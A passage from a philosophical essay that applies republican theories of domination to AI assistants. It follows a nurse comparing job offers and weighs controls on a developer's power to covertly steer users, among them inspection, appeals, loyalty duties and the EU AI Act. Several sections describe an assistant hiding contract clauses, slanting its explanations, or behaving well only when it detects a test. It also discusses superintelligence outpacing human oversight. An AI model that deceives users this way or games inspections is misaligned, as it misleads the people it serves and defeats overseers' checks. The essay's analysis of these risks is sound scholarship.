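Clark draws a harsher conclusion about the people who oversee AI. If systems become so capable that people can no longer evaluate their actions, nobody can make an informed decision to leave them alone. Clark's distinction would then classify every decline in people's readiness to intervene as capture, even if the AI had deceived nobody. That is too strong, because a patient who agrees to an operation she can't evaluate has made a poorly informed decision, but the surgeon hasn't captured her. Her consent is better described as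 weak evidence that the surgeon deserves her trust.

The power affects Ana differently if she knows about it. Pettit observes that everyone involved is likely to be aware of domination, and that this awareness is likely to produce fear or deference. An employee may watch her words even around a tolerant boss. Ana does not need to watch hers, but if she read about covert steering, she might reject a fair comparison or wonder years later whether she had really chosen the hospital. These doubts would make it harder for her to act on her own judgement. A nurse who had never heard of covert steering would not have them. Awareness could also help Ana if it led her to read the contracts.

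Undetectable steering also makes it hard for other people to know how far to hold her responsible. Suppose she had taken the clinic job, left after a year and owed thousands of pounds in training costs. She would be responsible for the debt if the assistant had told her about the repayment clause, but would have a good excuse if it had hidden the clause. Her record of the conversation might show which had happened, but her responsibility would be much harder to judge if the assistant had mentioned the clause and played it down. A power that nobody used would not change how responsible she was, though she might have trouble proving that nobody had used it.

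### Loss of skill through reliance

Krook argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI would gradually erode people's autonomy. He imagines a future system far more intelligent than humans that acts in their best interests. People would leave more and more decisions to it, from what to have for dinner to whom to date, because deciding for themselves would bring worse results. They would then lose their skill at critical thinking and decision-making for lack of practice, and institutions would come to prefer the machine's judgement to theirs.

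He compares this to conservatorship, which puts someone who cannot make decisions in their own interest under a guardian's care. The whole human race would be in that position, and people would have to choose between making worse decisions for themselves and submitting to the machine.

This argument would apply equally to an AI that could not mislead anyone. Someone who does every sum on a calculator may forget how to do long division, though the calculator has no power over him. Similarly, if Ana lost her ability to compare contracts, it would be because of how she had used the assistant, so the argument concerns an actual influence on her agency rather than an unused power.

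However, an unused power could grow as the person subject to it loses skill. After ten years of handing every contract to an assistant, Ana might no longer notice when a summary left something out. The developer could then mislead her more easily, even though it had not changed the assistant.

How much a lost skill matters to agency also depends on the skill. Krook holds that no reward could compensate for a loss of autonomy, but people give up many abilities without losing any control over their lives. A driver who can no longer read a paper map still decides where to go. Someone who could not say what she wanted from a job without asking an assistant would have lost an ability much more central to agency.

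The evidence for Krook's prediction is weak. He offers a philosophical argument about a machine that does not yet exist, and he reports no measurements. He cites other works for similar arguments, including a 2023 article on laziness and the loss of decision-making in education and a 2024 review of how over-reliance on AI dialogue systems affects students' cognitive abilities. Students are still acquiring these skills, so harm to their learning would not show that a nurse who could already read a contract would forget how. Krook also mentions industrialisation, which he says deskilled large parts of the workforce while raising demand for a smaller number of highly skilled workers. This describes changes in the labour market more than individuals losing the ability to think for themselves.

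The trust experiments by Jones and colleagues show how reliance develops, but not whether anyone's reasoning got worse. A better test would be to assign some people to use an assistant for a year and others to do without, and then ask both groups to compare two contracts unaided. The group that used the assistant might do better, because an assistant that keeps pointing out repayment clauses could teach people to look for them.

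## What would bring the power to steer under control

An assistant that taught Ana to read contracts would make her harder to mislead, but its developer could end the lessons at any time. According to the fourth premise of the argument, she does not control the capacity to steer her. She has some influence over it, since she can stop using the assistant, check its work or ask it to be fair. Whether this influence counts as control depends on which account of control is right, and philosophers of domination have given at least three.

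### Control by the person affected

Pettit holds that a person controls someone else's power over her if its holder can use it only on terms she imposes. Simpson explains that she needs enough influence to determine the direction in which the holder uses it. For example, a drinker might have a friend keep the key to his drinks cupboard and return it only after 24 hours' notice. The friend's power meets this condition because the drinker set the terms.

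Ana could make a similar arrangement with her assistant. Suppose she knows that a large salary can sway her too much, so she tells it to hide the pay in any job offer until she has read the rest. Ten minutes later she asks for the figure and it refuses. It is following her own instructions, so at first sight it dominates her no more than the friend dominates the drinker.

However, the drinker has more to rely on than his friend's promise. The cupboard is his, and if she never gave the key back he could call a locksmith. Ana has influence through a settings menu, but her instruction works only while the developer lets users give instructions of that kind. Simpson reports Pettit's parallel point about the state, that a government would still be "a law to itself" if citizens had equal influence over it only with its permission.

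Some decisions about an assistant also affect all its users, such as whether it should look for repayment clauses when nobody has asked it to. If Ana alone could settle these, she would have power over everyone else. Pettit would give every citizen an equal share of influence over the state, and users could presumably share control of an assistant through legislation or a vote. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the vast majority of citizens do not control their state in any meaningful way. Pettit could say that a fair share of control is enough, but then his definition of domination would rest on a moral judgement about fairness, which he has tried to avoid. And if an assistant had hundreds of millions of users, Ana's fair share would be tiny.

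### Public and enforced rules

In his earlier work, Frank Lovett argued that a power stops being arbitrary if rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. He did not require the people subject to the power to control it.

The Encyclopedia quotes Lovett's main example. One group in a society has acquired most of the power and uses it for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination, although the rules do not express the will of the people who suffer under them. He even allowed that segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might have stopped being systems of domination if the authorities had strictly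 followed explicit rules, though both would still have been oppressive.

Suppose a law allowed assistants to list first the employer that paid the developer most and to leave out one drawback of its offer, but nothing more. If everyone knew this rule and courts enforced it, Ana could expect a missing drawback and look for it. Lovett's account implies that the developer's power would then be under control. Pettit would object that other people wrote the rule for the developer's benefit and could change it without asking Ana.

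Christopher McCammon's work suggests why rules help. If a man can harass his neighbour however he likes, and a new rule then allows him to put her in the stocks but forbids him to whip her, he no longer decides what happens to her by consulting only himself. But a group can also write rules by consulting only itself, as white Southerners did, and the people outside the group then remain at its mercy. Lovett's more recent view, that any public constraint on the ability to frustrate people's choices might help to reduce domination, is easier to accept than his earlier suggestion that strict rules could end it.

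### Being forced to serve people's interests

Samuel Arnold and John Harris think Pettit's earliest account of arbitrary power was his best. On their version, power does not dominate people if something reliably makes its holder follow their interests, meaning what is good for all of them as citizens. The developer would not dominate Ana if it had to produce comparisons that served the people who asked for them, even if she never voted on anything and did not know the restraint existed.

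Lovett objects that this turns a worry about domination into a worry about the common good. People also disagree about what the common good is, so those who lose the argument will feel that someone else has imposed a view on them. A ministry short of nurses might sincerely believe that nurses are better off in public hospitals, and could then claim that a comparison slanted against the clinic helps Ana.

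The objection is weaker if the interest is in accurate information. Nurses disagree about whether an extra hour at home is worth more than higher pay, but hardly any would say they would rather not know about a repayment clause. Pettit's early account referred to interests that people would avow, so an inspector could ask users what they want a comparison to include. Victoria Costa's proposal would also help, because she would consider only ways of worsening someone's choice that seem wrong by ordinary moral standards, and lying to someone who has asked for advice is clearly one of them.

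One drawback of relying on what people avow is that a dominating power may have shaped it. The Encyclopedia notes this problem with accounts that define interests by what people actually value. On these accounts, someone whom propaganda has thoroughly won over does not count as dominated. Similarly, an assistant that had spent years persuading Ana not to bother with details could truthfully say that she had no wish to hear about them.

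The three accounts would judge some possible arrangements for Ana's assistant differently.

| Arrangement | Do users control the power? (Pettit) | Do public, enforced rules constrain it? (Lovett's earlier view) | Must it serve users' interests? (Arnold and Harris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a promise to be fair, which it can withdraw | No | No | No |
| A law lets assistants favour employers who pay, within limits that courts enforce | Not if users had no share in making the law | Yes | No |
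| Experts whom nobody elected write strict rules for fair comparisons, and courts enforce them | No | Yes | Yes, if the experts have judged users' interests correctly and must keep doing so |
| A legislature that citizens control makes the same rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |

Under all three, the restraint has to hold even if the developer wants to remove it. To test a measure, suppose the developer's directors decide tonight to send as many nurses as possible to the clinic, by lying if necessary. The measure passes if Ana would still get a fair comparison in the morning, or if the directors would face penalties serious enough to stop them from trying. An assistant's trained-in values fail this test because the directors could have it retrained.

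### Leaving for a rival assistant

Lovett once argued that a person who can easily leave a relationship probably doesn't depend on it enough to be dominated. A worker who could easily get an equally good job has little to fear from her boss. Ana could switch to another assistant in minutes, so she seems to be in an even stronger position.

But the worker is safe because her boss controls her through the threat of dismissal, which doesn't frighten someone who could quickly start another job. Being free to leave doesn't make a lie any less effective on someone who believes it. If every rival developer could also slant its comparisons at will, Ana's freedom to switch would only let her choose which of them to depend on.

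The holder of a power may also be able to make leaving harder. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) describes how Twitter blocked links to Mastodon, a decentralised alternative, after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The developer of an assistant could refuse to let users take their saved conversations to a competitor. People might also lose more by giving up assistants altogether if, as Maas argues, their basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems.

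Rivals are more useful as a second opinion. If Ana asked two assistants from independent developers to compare the contracts, and only one mentioned the repayment clause, she would know to look for it. Second opinions could also protect nurses who never sought one. If 50,000 nurses a year asked for such comparisons and one in ten consulted a second assistant, a developer that hid the clause from everyone would risk up to 5,000 of them noticing. It would have to take that risk into account whatever its motives.

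The protection would disappear if the clinic paid both developers, or if both products ran on the same model. Users might also mistake a deliberate omission for an ordinary error. Somebody would have to collect the discrepancies before anyone could see that they all favoured the same employer.

### Explanation and appeal

Hamilton argues that users need what Pettit calls "antipower", a reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern their lives. A right to demand an explanation and to appeal is a familiar form of it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, divides accountability into three standard parts. People must be able to see what an institution does, require it to justify its decisions, and impose consequences if it performs badly.

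Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think algorithms could sometimes reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less room for discretion. They add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge its decisions. Otherwise the algorithm might simply transmit the will of its makers.

A customer whom the bank turns down at least knows there is a decision to challenge, but Ana may not. If she asks why the assistant recommended the clinic, a slanted assistant can slant its explanation too, so a right to an explanation fails the test unless she can check the answer.

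The law could make checking easier by requiring an assistant to quote the clauses it relied on and list those it left out. A developer that wanted to hide the repayment clause would then have to falsify the list, which anyone with the contract could expose. The law could also require the developer to keep a record of the conversation that it could not alter. If Ana took the clinic job and a bill for her training arrived a year later, she could take the record to court, and the court could make the developer pay. A developer that expected to pay such bills would have a reason not to hide the clause, whether or not it cared about nurses.

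Rost doubts that appeals of this kind could control a superintelligence. People can contest a decision effectively only if they can tell when a power has been abused, and Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. Legislatures can delegate work to central banks and other expert bodies because they can monitor the results and take the work back. A superintelligence might reverse this relationship, since it would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. People can understand a job contract, so a solicitor could still show a court that a summary of one was misleading. An appeal would be harder to judge if Ana had asked which career would make her happiest, because nobody could confidently say what a fair answer would have been.

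### Outside inspection

Inspectors can look for patterns that no single user could see. Suppose an inspector invents 300 pairs of job offers, puts a clause in each pair that any fair comparison would mention, and submits them as if they came from ordinary nurses. If the assistant slants one comparison in 100 at random, the chance that it slants at least one of the 300 is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300).

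However, if the developer slants comparisons only for Ana, or only when one of the offers comes from this clinic, testing with invented offers will not detect it. Test samples are therefore better at preventing the steering of whole populations than of one person. The developer could also make its product behave well whenever it recognised a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software reduced emissions in the laboratory.

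To catch targeted steering, inspectors would need to see how the developer produces the comparisons. They might examine the assistant's standing instructions, its training data, and a log of every change. They might also interview employees without a manager present. A director who wanted to mislead nurses would then have to keep the plan out of the company's records and hide it from the staff.

Inspection passes the test only if the developer cannot refuse entry or dismiss the inspector, and if someone can act on a bad report. Rost adds that the power to correct or shut down a governing system must not require abilities that the people who hold it lack. A restaurant inspector can close a dirty kitchen without being able to cook. Similarly, a regulator should be able to suspend an assistant after finding slanted comparisons, even if nobody can explain exactly how the model produced them.

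### Ownership and loyalty

The drinker could call a locksmith because he owned the cupboard. Ana could similarly keep her own copy of an AI model, since some developers publish their models for people to run on their own computers. The developer could not change her copy, so it would keep giving the same comparison even if the directors changed their minds.

The developer might still have slanted the model before Ana downloaded it. She could not discover this by inspecting the model herself, but thousands of other people could test the same version, and their results would stay valid for as long as she kept it. Tests of an assistant that runs on the company's computers are a poor guide to the version users will get after the next update. Ana would give up some of this protection each time she installed a new version. Models that run on a home computer are also usually less capable than the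 best commercial ones.

People could also own an assistant together. Hoeksema considers democratic group ownership and public service media as alternatives to private ownership of digital platforms. A nurses' union might run an assistant for its members, who could vote out a board that slanted the assistant's advice. Ana would then have a real share of control. But if the union had members at the hospital and none at the clinic, the board would have its own reason to favour the hospital, and a majority of members might approve.

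Alternatively, the law could leave the assistant with the developer but impose a duty of loyalty to the user, like the duty a solicitor owes a client. The developer could not put the clinic's interests ahead of Ana's, and she could sue if it did. This duty would cover more than a ban on lying. Philosophers disagree about whether flattery or listing options in a favourable order counts as interference, but a court would not have to settle that question if it found that the developer had chosen the order to please the clinic.

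Rost thinks that theories based on this kind of duty leave more room than others for giving an AI a limited role in government. They require that the AI act in people's interests and that people can end the arrangement, but not that people choose who acts for them. Rost notes, however, that people must be able to oversee the AI. A dishonest solicitor can still steal from a client, and the main deterrents are the risks of being audited, losing his licence or going to prison. Without comparable enforcement, a developer's duty of loyalty would be little more than a promise. Judges would also have to decide what loyalty requires when a user's wishes and interests conflict, for example if she asks to hear only good things about a job.

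### Less memory and no stake in the choice

Other measures would change what the assistant knows or what the developer stands to gain. An assistant that forgot each conversation could not use a fear of debt that Ana had mentioned two years earlier. But in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model some personal information made it only slightly more persuasive, and an assistant needs no memory to leave out a clause. The developer would also have to be unable to quietly remove this limit on memory. Ana would have to explain her circumstances again each time she asked for help.

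The law could also ban the clinic from paying the developer for recruits. Britain did something similar at the end of 2012, when it stopped financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommended. If the developer earns the same wherever Ana works, it has less reason to mislead her, but it is just as able to do so. It might also have another motive, such as a director's political views about private medicine.

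Carter and Kramer would therefore count the ban as a clear gain in freedom, while Pettit could support it only as a way of reducing the risk. The ban would also be much easier to enforce than a rule about fairness, because payments leave records.

### Two European rules

In Pettit's view, Ana could complain to the state even if the developer had done nothing wrong. She would be asking the state to correct an imbalance of power, which it is better placed to do than any other bystander. He thinks a good law protects people just by existing, as antibodies protect people from diseases they may never have heard of. Ana could benefit from a law against slanted comparisons without knowing about it.

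The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of roughly this kind. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

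Hiding the repayment clause would probably count as deceptive, and Ana could not make an informed decision without it. She would struggle to prove that she would otherwise have stayed at the hospital, but the article also covers groups, so a regulator might rely on statistics about many nurses. Harm could be the hardest condition to meet. If she left early and owed thousands of pounds, she might have a case. If she stayed at the clinic and earned more than before, the developer could argue that it had harmed nobody, even though it had tricked her into a different career. A republican would think she had a serious complaint in both cases.

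The prohibition has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, they also add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December. Article 5(1)(a) passes the test as a restraint on the developer to the extent that the developer's directors expect to be caught if they break it.

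The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks before releasing such a model: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation it covers is mainly the kind that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

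Unlike Article 5(1)(a), the code is therefore about what a model could do, which is closer to what worries republicans. However, an assessment doesn't take any power away. Developers who sign must report to the EU's AI Office, but they write their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as they set the capability thresholds in their safety policies. A model that could mislead individual nurses about their contracts might easily meet those criteria.

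Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out. The Act still requires all developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they sign. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to enforce this duty with fines. It is hard to say so soon whether this will restrain anyone in practice.

Hamilton doubts that individual states can hold technology companies to account, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than governments can respond. The EU can regulate across many states, but its rules would not protect a nurse in Ohio unless the developer chose to apply them everywhere.

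### Promises that developers can withdraw

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that a new version of the policy dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge concerned dangerous AI in general and had little to do with advice about jobs, but a developer that promised fair comparisons in the same way could also drop that promise.

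Anthropic may have had good reasons. A company that stopped while its rivals carried on might only let a less careful one take the lead. But this shows how competition can make a sincere promise harder to keep, so users would need to trust the company's commercial position as well as its character. A law that bound every developer would ease that pressure.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

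An external auditor is an external check only if a company would face a penalty for ceasing to cooperate. Pettit raises the same issue about Kolodny's proposals for restraining state officials, such as requiring them to serve impersonal reasons and to answer to other citizens. A constitution could force officials to meet these conditions, or officials could choose to meet them because it is right. Pettit thinks Kolodny leaves it unclear which he means. An accord that signatories can abandon at will relies on their choosing to comply, even if every clause in it would make a good law.

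Consulting people doesn't remove the problem either. Hoeksema recounts that Musk asked Twitter's users in December 2022 whether he should step down as head of the company, and promised to abide by the result. More than 17 million people voted, and 57.5% said yes. A few months later he handed over the job of chief executive, but he still owned the company. The users had no power to hold the vote themselves or to enforce the result.

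Public promises still give users some protection. If a developer promised fair comparisons and then let the clinic pay to skew them, its reputation would suffer more than if it had promised nothing, and its staff might object. This works only if people find out, so promises are least reliable against steering that nobody notices. A promise becomes a much stronger check if the developer puts it in a contract with its users, because they can then sue if it is broken.

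### What control would cost

Strict controls could make assistants less useful. If a developer had to pay whenever its assistant left out something important, the safest comparison would list every term in both contracts, and Ana would have to find the important ones herself. A developer that feared accusations of steering might also forbid its assistant to recommend anything. That would be a loss to someone who wanted a frank opinion, and a greater one to a blind man who relied on his assistant to tell him which letters mattered.

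Large companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones, so a regulator that demanded months of testing might leave Ana with fewer assistants to choose from and less chance of an independent second opinion. Inspectors looking for targeted steering might also want to read real conversations, in which people discuss their illnesses and marriages.

The regulator could also become a new source of domination. If the regulator could tell developers what a fair comparison must include, a government that needed nurses in public hospitals could tell the regulator to make every assistant stress the risks of private clinics. One instruction might reach the users of every assistant in the country, whereas a dishonest developer could mislead only its own users. People can also stop using an assistant much more easily than they can leave a state. Kolodny notes that the state has extensive reach,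 faces few limits on what it can do to people and is almost impossible to escape.

Kolodny thinks that republicans cannot solve this problem, because each citizen would have to turn the state's commands into commands she gave herself. Pettit replies that nobody could do that, since citizens disagree about what the state should command. He says they need to constrain the state together, in a way that also protects each of them from it. For the regulator, this might mean that the law lists what it may demand, that it has to publish every instruction, and that developers and users can challenge the regulator in court.

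A vote alone would not bring the power to steer under control. Hamilton criticises Jamie Susskind's proposal that algorithms should meet the community's democratically determined moral standards, because a majority's standards can violate the freedom of some members. Most citizens are patients and few are nurses, so a majority might vote for a rule that assistants should discourage nurses from leaving public hospitals. Even with an equal vote, Ana would need a court that could strike the rule down.

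Several separate checks are usually safer than one, since a bribed inspector might still have to face an honest judge. Rost warns that this advantage could disappear if AI systems became far more capable than people. The checks would begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to understand what the system is doing. They could also fail together much sooner if the inspector, the judge and the journalists covering the case all used the same assistant to read the developer's records. To prevent that, at least some of them would have to be able to read the records themselves.
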